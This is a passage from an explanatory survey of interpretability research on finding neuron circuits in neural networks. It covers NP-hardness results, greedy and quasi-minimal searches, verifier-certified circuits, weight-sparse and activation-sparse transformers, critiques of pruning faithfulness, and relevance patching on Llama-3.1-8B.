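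Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that match a model on test data sometimes fail on other data. A simpler explanation is that the test data did not cover the cases where the circuit fails. The theorem implies that no fast general method is likely to close the gap by finding small circuits that work on every input.

### Where the hardness comes from

The proof for sufficient circuits is a reduction from clique, a problem already known to be hard. The clique problem is to find *k* people in a group who all know one another, given a list of who knows whom. The proof builds a network in which finding a small circuit would solve this problem.

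The network has four layers. One input neuron feeds a neuron for each person. Each pair of acquaintances has a neuron that fires only if the neurons for both people fire. A group of *k* people contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and the output neuron fires only if at least that many pair neurons fire.

Suppose *k* is 3 and there are four people, A, B, C and D. A, B and C all know one another, and D knows only C. The network then has one input neuron, four neurons for the people, four for the pairs who know each other and one output neuron, for a total of 10. A circuit that makes the output fire needs three pair neurons and the neurons of everyone in those pairs. The pairs AB, BC and AC involve only three people, so with the input and output that circuit has eight neurons. If the four people instead form a ring, in which each knows only two neighbours, any three pairs involve all four people and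 the smallest circuit has nine neurons. An eight-neuron circuit therefore exists exactly when three people all know one another.

The same construction works for any group and any *k*, so a fast method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit would also find cliques quickly. A clique of three people is easy to find by trying every trio, but the search becomes hard as *k* grows.

The construction also shows why shallow networks are no easier. The network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however many people there are, and the size of the circuit depends only on *k*. Since clique is W[1]-hard for *k*, finding the circuit stays hard even when all of these quantities are small together. Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits. Sufficient circuits can be found by trying every subset when the total number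 of neurons is small, or when depth and width are both limited, but neither condition holds for a language model.

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but the proof doesn't rule out a guarantee of, say, at most twice the smallest size. For necessary circuits and patching, the proofs rule out a guarantee within any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

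### Greedy deletion on five neurons

Many practical searches, including ACDC, delete one part at a time and keep each deletion that does little damage. A hypothetical network with five neurons shows how this can go wrong. Neuron A outputs 3, neurons B, C, D and E output 1 each, and the network gives the right answer if the sum is at least 3. With all five in place the sum is 7. The search tries the neurons in alphabetical order:

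| Neuron tested | Sum if the search deletes it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | delete |
| B | 3 | delete |
| C | 2 | keep |
| D | 2 | keep |
| E | 2 | keep |

The search ends with C, D and E, which form a subset-minimal circuit because removing any combination of them breaks it. But A alone also gives the right answer, so the smallest circuit has one neuron instead of three. The search has also discarded the neuron that contributes most, so its result is a poor guide to how much each neuron contributes.

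If the search had tried deleting the neurons in the order B, C, D, E, A, it would have ended with A alone. When adding neurons never stops a circuit from working, as in this network, some order always leads to the smallest circuit, because the search could begin by deleting everything outside it. Here, trying the neurons with the smallest outputs first finds that circuit. In the clique network, every pair neuron has the same output, so this rule cannot determine the order. A fast way to find the right order in every such network would also solve the clique problem quickly.

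The five-neuron network has five subset-minimal circuits: A alone, and each of the four sets of three neurons from B, C, D and E. Such redundancy makes it easier to find a circuit, but several circuits then fit equally well.

### Quasi-minimal circuits and other tractable cases

Adolfi and colleagues propose giving up most of what minimality requires. In a quasi-minimal circuit, the researcher knows of at least one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, and any of the others may be unnecessary. Finding one takes a binary search:

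1. Put the neurons in any order. With none deleted the network works, and with all of them deleted it fails.
2. Delete the neurons in the first half of the order and run the network.
3. If it still works, continue with a larger number of deletions. If it fails, continue with a smaller number. Each time, test the midpoint between the largest number known to work and the smallest known to fail.
4. Stop when deleting some number of neurons works and deleting one more fails. The neurons that remain before that last deletion form the circuit, and the last one deleted is the breaking point.

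If the neurons in the five-neuron network are ordered B, C, D, A, E, deleting the first two leaves a sum of 5 and deleting the first three leaves 4, both of which work. Deleting the first four leaves 1, which fails. The search therefore returns A and E, with A as the breaking point, and cannot detect that E is unnecessary.

The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, *n*, so the 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B need about 19 tests. Each test runs the network, and Adolfi and colleagues put the total at roughly n log n steps. Ordering the neurons by a gradient score would tend to give smaller circuits. Hadad and colleagues compare this search with ones that meet stronger requirements. One greedy pass takes *n* tests, and repeating the passes until no single part can be removed may take around n²/2 tests, or about 10¹¹ for the same model.

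Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. They say this explains why its circuits can be useful yet contain unnecessary parts, and why its performance varies so much between tasks.

The robustness problem is also manageable when the chosen group is small, since the search only has to try the subsets of that group. The six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an" have 64 subsets, and testing all of them on one prompt takes seconds. Finding such a group among hundreds of thousands of neurons is difficult, but researchers can then test completely how its members compensate for each other on known prompts.

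No one yet knows whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy deletion finds one whenever adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Real networks often violate this condition because some neurons make the right answer less likely.

### Guarantees over a continuous range

Ordinary searches test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a circuit that passes may fail on a slightly different input. Suppose a circuit leaves out a neuron that outputs ReLU(x − 2) and feeds the answer's logit with a weight of 5. At x = 2 the neuron outputs 0, so leaving it out changes nothing. At x = 2.2 it outputs 0.2, so leaving it out lowers the logit by 1.

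The method that Hadad and colleagues published in February 2026 rules out such failures within a stated range. It offers two guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** For every input within a small distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ. The neurons outside the circuit stay at fixed values.
- **Patching robustness.** On the chosen examples, the same limit holds for every combination of values that the outside neurons take when the network runs on any input in a continuous range.

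To certify a circuit, they use a neural network verifier, a program that determines whether any input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. In the example above, with *x* between 1.8 and 2.2 and a δ of 0.5, the verifier would reject the circuit even if every sampled input had *x* at 2 or below. For patching robustness, the two halves have separate inputs, and the neurons outside the circuit in the copy take their activations from the full network.

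Verifiers can solve these problems exactly for ReLU networks, but they often save time by computing outer bounds on the outputs instead. Approval based on these bounds still proves that a circuit is sound. If the bounds are too loose, however, the verifier may fail to approve a sound circuit, and the search then keeps parts it could have deleted.

Hadad and colleagues ran greedy deletion on image classifiers from the verification literature, once with sampled tests and once with the verifier. The circuits were made up of neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the others. Each result is an average over 100 circuits.

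| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: units in circuit | Sampling: circuits that hold over the whole range | Verifier: time | Verifier: units in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

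All the verified circuits hold over the whole range because the search deletes a part only if the circuit still passes verification without it. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative, since avoiding those failures took at most about three extra units on average. Verified search took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computing time. The results for patching were similar. Depending on the dataset, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values held over the continuous range, and certified searches took from three minutes to an hour and a half.

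They also looked for the smallest certified circuit indirectly, using blocking sets, which are groups of neurons whose removal makes the whole network fail. If adding parts never breaks a circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one neuron from each blocking set, and the smallest group that does so is the smallest circuit. In the five-neuron network, the smallest blocking sets each consist of A and any two other neurons. A belongs to all of them, so the smallest circuit is A alone, which greedy deletion in alphabetical order missed.

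Finding the smallest such group is NP-complete, though existing solvers can often do it. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three units, which gives a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit matched this bound, proving it was the smallest possible. This was the slowest of their methods, and it would not work on a language model as it stands, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹⁶ sets of three MLP neurons, each needing its own verification.

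The limits of current verifiers are another obstacle to certifying circuits. According to Hadad and colleagues, these verifiers can handle models with millions of parameters, including moderately large image classifiers, but still have major difficulties with transformers. Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer with thousands of times as many parameters, so certifying circuits in models of that size would require large advances in verification.

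### From worst cases to trained language models

Transformers contain MLP layers, so Adolfi and colleagues believe their results are relevant to neuron-level searches in language models. On the pessimistic reading, no future method will quickly find the smallest circuit in every model, and heuristics will keep missing some circuits. Adolfi and colleagues point out that existing heuristics often give different results from one another and return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They take this as evidence that trained networks don't have a structure that makes the search easy.

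The failures of heuristics are fairly weak evidence that circuit discovery is hard in principle, because a heuristic can also fail on an easy problem. Gradient scores miss important neurons when later ones are saturated, and ACDC's results change with the threshold and the measure, whether or not the problem is NP-hard.

Circuit discovery may be easier in practice than in the worst case, because a network trained to predict text may have little in common with one built to encode a clique puzzle. Training might favour circuits that stand out clearly, or produce so many alternative circuits that a search easily finds one. A huge number of possible circuits doesn't by itself make a problem hard, since the quasi-minimal problem has just as many and is tractable. The runs in which greedy deletion reached the proven minimum show that small trained networks can be easier than the worst case. Those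 runs involved image classifiers with circuits of a few dozen units at most, so they are weak evidence about language models. Adolfi and colleagues accept that helpful structure is possible in principle, and recommend looking for it so that algorithms can be designed to exploit it.

The theorems also concern a different problem from the one most researchers try to solve. They are about finding a circuit within a strict size limit that reproduces the network's output exactly, and in most of the proofs that output is a single yes or no. A researcher studying a language model may be content with 200 neurons where 120 would do, or with a circuit that recovers 90% of the logit difference. The approximation results cover only leniency about size, and for sufficient circuits they don't rule out an algorithm that guarantees a circuit within a fixed multiple of the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues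 list allowing some error in the output as a question for future work.

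## Training models with few connections so that circuits can be read, 2025–2026

Adolfi and colleagues recommended looking for structure in trained networks that would make circuits easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes an attempt to create such structure through training. The team trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which limits how far training can spread one concept across many neurons.

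### Holding most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights in use and gradually lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

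The researchers define nodes as the model's smallest units. A node is a single neuron, a single channel (one coordinate) of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges, with the read and write points as the other two nodes.

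A weight-sparse model's residual stream can't be rotated freely the way an ordinary transformer's can, because rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero. The stream's coordinates are therefore better candidates for meaningful units.

To extract circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. They then learned a mask that switches each node on or off. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, used a similar mask on the edges of ordinary models.

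Each switch has the same setting at every token position and on every prompt, so the resulting circuit describes a whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. The search is sensitive to its hyperparameters, and the researchers tuned them with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

### Closing a string, neuron by neuron

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, including two neurons, and works in two steps:

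1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quote of either kind. Gao and colleagues call it the quote detector. A second neuron, the quote type classifier, is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the type classifier as its value. The final token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. A positive result favours the double closing quote and a negative one the single quote.

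Suppose the string so far has ten tokens, and the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 while the other nine get 0. The head then puts e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of its attention on the quote. If the type classifier outputs 1 at the quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94. The head would have nothing to copy without the type classifier, and without the quote detector it would spread its attention evenly and output only 0.1.

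| Neurons left in place | Head's output |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.94 |
| Type classifier only | 0.10 |
| Quote detector only | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

With these invented numbers, the type classifier has a Shapley value of 0.52 and the quote detector has 0.42. These scores are close and don't show that the detector locates the quote while the classifier identifies its type, but the weights do. In this circuit, a researcher can name the neurons and explain how they work together.

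Gao and colleagues used their whole training distribution to test the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss, even outside the task. Only some of the nodes in the circuit have the same meaning throughout the training text.

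The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by studying the weights, without first choosing a task, which is how Olah's team found circuits in InceptionV1.

### Counting brackets

A larger circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It has three steps:

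- An attention channel in layer 2 detects opening brackets.
- Its head attends almost equally to every earlier token, so it computes the average of the detector over the text so far. The head writes this average to one residual channel as a measure of nesting depth.
- A head in layer 4 turns the measure into a yes-or-no signal. It favours two closing brackets when the measure is high enough.

The head averages over tokens instead of counting brackets, and the researchers used this to predict errors. For example, if the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the head correctly signals a nested list. With the same two brackets among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1 and the head no longer signals one. The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, as did dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all weights nonzero) of similar ability. An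 unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, in which the model put two closing brackets on a flat list. These predictions are better evidence than a good score for the circuit in isolation, because they concern the whole model's behaviour on new inputs.

Gao and colleagues manually simplified the diagram of this circuit to seven nodes and four edges. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons and rescaled the remaining signals to compensate. They argue that the omitted parts mainly amplify signals already present. Replacing the outputs of those parts with simple linear functions eliminated about 80% of the loss caused by removing them. The omitted parts have 1,217 edges, compared with 283 for the six channels in the main circuit. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without starting from the task.

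Gao and colleagues took about one researcher-day to interpret each of three circuits, including using activation patching to test their description of each node. Interpreting the curve detectors in InceptionV1 took months. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because Gao and colleagues chose circuits that seemed simple and investigated them less exhaustively. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is only partly understood.

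### Circuit size, necessity and scale

Gao and colleagues also trained a dense model with about the same loss on the training text as the sparse model, and pruned both on all 20 tasks. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The two models predict code about equally well, so the smaller circuits are not simply the result of a weaker model.

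These circuits reach the target loss with every other node fixed at its average activation, and in that sense they are sufficient for the task. The researchers also tested whether each circuit was necessary by removing it and leaving the rest of the network in place, which severely damaged performance.

Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training also improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues did not manage to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in their small models, some concepts in the more complex tasks remain spread across several nodes that also do other things.

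### Why sparse weights are expensive

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, because graphics processors (GPUs) are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the hardware that multiplies these blocks reaches about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the GPU can either multiply whole blocks that are mostly zeros or use the slower hardware to process only the nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found the slower hardware preferable only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

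Training also takes extra computation and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the program calculates a gradient for every weight, including those currently at zero. The optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The first half of training also uses many more weights than the finished model does.

Better software could recover some of this loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way and hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Researchers could then check whether patterns found in those models recur in larger ones. The extra compute is harder to justify if ordinary neurons turn out to be good enough for finding circuits. Arora and colleagues report that about 100 MLP neurons can control subject–verb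 agreement in an ordinary language model.

### Bridges to existing models

Most people who want to understand a model already have a dense one. For them, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside it, connected by "bridges". The bridge before each attention and MLP layer has one part that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another that translates them back. Training penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

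A researcher can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its channels and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the string-closing task, they used a prompt with a double quote and shifted the quote-type channel towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In the other task, they changed a channel that marks lines such as "while True", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose as expected, but less steeply.

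These results are preliminary, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the channels by hand, and changing a dense model's output in the expected direction doesn't show that it computes the answer through the same steps as the sparse one. The bridges also don't show which of the dense model's neurons are responsible, because each bridge translates a sparse channel into a direction in the dense model's residual stream, which may involve many neurons.

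Another approach is to approximate a trained model's weight matrices with sparse factors, as Yan and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They report that the method still works when they replace every attention and MLP matrix, provided they then fine-tune the nonzero values. One variant of the method needs no data.

### Are the pruned circuits really there?

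The most direct challenge came in February 2026 from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for predicting "he" or "she" to match a name and for a simplified version of indirect object identification. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but four experiments support Drori's objection that they can misrepresent what the full model does.

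Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to output "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task.

In the full model, one head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value channels that respond almost exclusively to names. It therefore omits the step the full model uses to find the name.

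One node in a question-mark circuit separates questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence does not indicate whether the sentence is a question.

Pruning can produce a circuit that follows a different rule from the full model. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right answer is "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model must have matched the first person's gender, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts,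 so they were choosing the opposite of the second person's gender.

Pruning can create a behaviour that the full model lacks. Suppose that when the name is female, node P adds 3 to the logit of "when" and node Q subtracts 3. Their effects cancel, so the full model never predicts "when" on that basis. If the search keeps P and removes Q, the remaining circuit predicts "when" after female names. P and its weights are part of the full model, but the behaviour exists only because the search removed Q. The more nodes a model has, the more such combinations a search can exploit.

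Drori found another loophole in normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing most nodes makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation magnifies what is left, and a small push towards the right answer becomes a large one. When Drori held the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits grew much larger. On the two-name task, these larger circuits generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this doesn't fully solve the problem.

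Drori's pruning sets removed nodes to zero, whereas the original method, by Gao and colleagues, replaces them with averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp" but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since they generally had not in the commenter's similar experiments.

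Another commenter proposed a stricter test. Once the search has chosen a circuit, a second program selects which other nodes to remove, leaving the rest running, to try to make the circuit fail. In the example above, it would leave Q in place and the false circuit would fail. The program must remove the same nodes for every prompt in a batch, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

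The criticism applies most to the sixteenfold difference in size, which relies on automatic pruning. The bracket circuit has stronger support, because it predicted errors that the full model then made. The necessity test also provides some support, since removing a circuit that the model doesn't use should do little harm. But the test can't show that each node has the same role in the full model as in the circuit.

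Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that they found much harder to satisfy. Causal scrubbing requires a circuit to keep working when the nodes outside it take any values they had on the training text, not just their averages. Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile.

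### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning finds the weights used for one chosen task, but a weight may serve several tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters, anywhere in the training text. They set one MLP weight to zero and found the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the chosen rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

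To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with it restored where the rule applies. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀).

They repeat the calculation with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply, and call the result the inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00100. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.00010, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.00095, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.95, which is 0.9. A weight passes if its rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

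A rule might fit only the text it came from, so the researchers test it on new text. The stricter version of the test uses ten new samples and requires the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Weights that pass on one fresh sample | Weights that pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
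| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The ICML 2026 workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, in line with the looser test. The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models pass. The choice of language model can change the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stays the same.

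Sparse training makes single weights easier to explain, but even in the best case 85% of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test. Some of these may have a clear meaning that the rules can't express, because the rules describe tokens and their neighbours, not ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even when a weight passes, its rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it does.

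The language model wrote a separate rule for each of the nine nonzero input weights of one neuron that responds to numbers. Several of these rules concern numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. The label "detects digits" is correct for this neuron but omits the differences between its inputs.

### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

A network can be made sparse by limiting its activity as well as by setting weights to zero. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes limits on how often features are active from limits on the connections between them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) limits only activity and keeps the weights dense. Its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but at every token it keeps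 only the eight most active and sets the rest to zero.

A language model tested 100 of the neurons by describing each one and using the description to predict which passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with equal loss and 50% for guessing. Predictions for a dense model with the same number of neurons were right 66.7% of the time, so the improvement comes mainly from limiting activity, not from the extra width.

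Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the neurons behind one prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and built up a circuit by beam search, which extends several promising candidates at once. With P as the probability of "eat", they define

faithfulness = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

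completeness = P(circuit removed) / P(full model).

A circuit of 11 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2 (for completeness, 0 is best). The circuit alone therefore gives "eat" a probability of about 0.93, and the model without the circuit gives it about 0.20. Unlike the scores used for ordinary models, these scores do not subtract a baseline measured with every neuron off.

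Neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Other neurons in the first two layers respond to hunger and to named characters, and neurons in later layers promote verbs and finally "eat". To check this, the researchers forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

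On 14 of 15 more prompts, the search found circuits of 50 neurons or fewer that reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. Circuits this small are easier to find when few neurons are active. If each of the ten words in the prompt about Jack is one token, at most 400 of the model's neuron activations are nonzero. But each circuit explains only one prompt, and the search removes only neurons, so the attention heads keep working and may do much of the computation.

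Sparse activity reduces model quality much less than sparse weights do. The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. They have not tested this on larger models or more varied text.

The researchers see the model mainly as a testbed, because other methods can be checked against its known neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on its middle MLP layer and compared the learned features with the vectors that the neurons add to the residual stream. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the transcoder's features scored 0.71 on average and the autoencoder's 0.47. The transcoder did clearly better, but it did not fully recover the neurons, even with the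 right number of features and active units.

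## Tracing circuits neuron by neuron in ordinary language models, 2026

Weight-sparse training makes neurons easier to read, but it takes a lot of compute and produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one. Arora and colleagues study neuron circuits in ordinary models, in a paper posted in January 2026 and presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that neurons looked worse than they should have in earlier comparisons because researchers measured the outputs of MLP layers instead of the activations inside them, and scored the units with a noisy method. When both choices are changed, neuron circuits are about as small as circuits of SAE features.

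### Activations and outputs

Marks and colleagues counted the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as "neurons", whereas Arora and colleagues use the activations inside the layer, before it mixes them to produce that output.

The nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which ties the activations to particular axes. Suppose a layer of two neurons has totals of 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by a quarter turn, the totals become (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the layer computes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. Training can give a single activation in this basis its own meaning, but this isn't guaranteed. The layer's output goes straight into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

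Mixing also spreads each neuron's contribution across many output coordinates. An active neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds a vector of 4,096 numbers, generally few of them zero, to the layer's output, so a circuit built from output coordinates needs a great many of them to preserve that neuron's contribution. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output coordinates. The important output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the important activations were spread more evenly through the model, so activations are more useful for finding intermediate steps.

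### Relevance patching

To score the neurons, Arora and colleagues use relevance patching (RelP). Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published the method in 2025. Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons. Like attribution patching, it multiplies an activation by a gradient, but it simplifies the model before computing the gradient:

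1. Run the model on the prompt as usual.
2. Freeze the nonlinear parts at their values in that run. The attention patterns and the divisors that normalise the residual stream become constants. Llama's nonlinearity is SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, and σ(z) becomes a constant too.
3. Wherever two signals multiply each other, as they do inside each Llama neuron, halve the gradient.
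4. Run one backward pass from the measure of the behaviour, and give each neuron the score (h − h′) · gradient, where *h* is its activation on the original prompt and *h′* its activation on the altered one. If there is no altered prompt, *h′* is zero.

Normalisation shows why freezing helps. Dividing a single positive number *x* by its own size always gives 1, so the slope is zero and an ordinary gradient gives *x* no credit. If *x* is 2 and we freeze the divisor at 2, the slope is ½ and the credit is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole output.

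The halving prevents double counting. A Llama neuron computes σ(g) · g · u, where *g* and *u* are two weighted sums of the same inputs. Suppose the only input is x = 1, with g = 2x and u = 3x, and σ(g) is frozen at 0.88. The activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. The slope is 0.88 × 12 = 10.56, twice the activation, because *x* acts through both sums. Halving the slope gives *x* the correct credit of 5.28. Arora and colleagues prove that under these rules the scores of a component's inputs always add up to its output. Integrated gradients have the same property when applied to a model's inputs, but need many backward passes to approximate it. Arora and colleagues used ten passes per prompt for integrated gradients and one for relevance patching, so 300 prompts take 300 backward passes with relevance patching instead of 3,000.

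As with attribution graphs, freezing the attention patterns means that a neuron gets no credit if it matters only because it changes where a head attends. Some kinds of saturation also remain a problem. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) with *x* at 2, the ReLU outputs zero, so its frozen multiplier is zero and *x* still gets no credit. Two neurons that can substitute for each other in this way would both score zero.

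Relevance patching has a clearer advantage on single neurons than on the MIB benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. On Llama 3.1, relevance patching and plain attribution patching both had an average gap of 0.08, slightly better than the 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients.

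### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues repeated Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B. Each example pairs a sentence opening, such as "The secretaries near the cars", with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. They measured the logit difference between the singular and plural verb forms. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 to test it. They ranked the units by score, kept the top *k* and set the rest to their average activations.

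They compared MLP activations with MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and with published SAEs trained on each of the last three. When they scored units with integrated gradients, the SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than the neurons. With relevance patching, the difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. That is less than 0.01% of the roughly 2.3 million neurons in the model when each is counted separately at every position of a five-word sentence.

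The result does not depend on matched pairs. When the researchers found the circuits from the original sentences alone, the activations again needed far fewer units than the other choices. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, but they used only integrated gradients. In those tests, the neurons came close to the SAEs without clearly matching them.

In one circuit of 500 nodes, the neurons examined more closely make sense for the task. At the subject and the preposition after it, many are in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, most are in the final layers, including one that fires just before forms of "be" in several languages. The circuit can't show how the information that "secretaries" is plural reaches the end of the sentence, because attention heads carry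 it there and the graph contains only neurons.

### Many more connections than neurons

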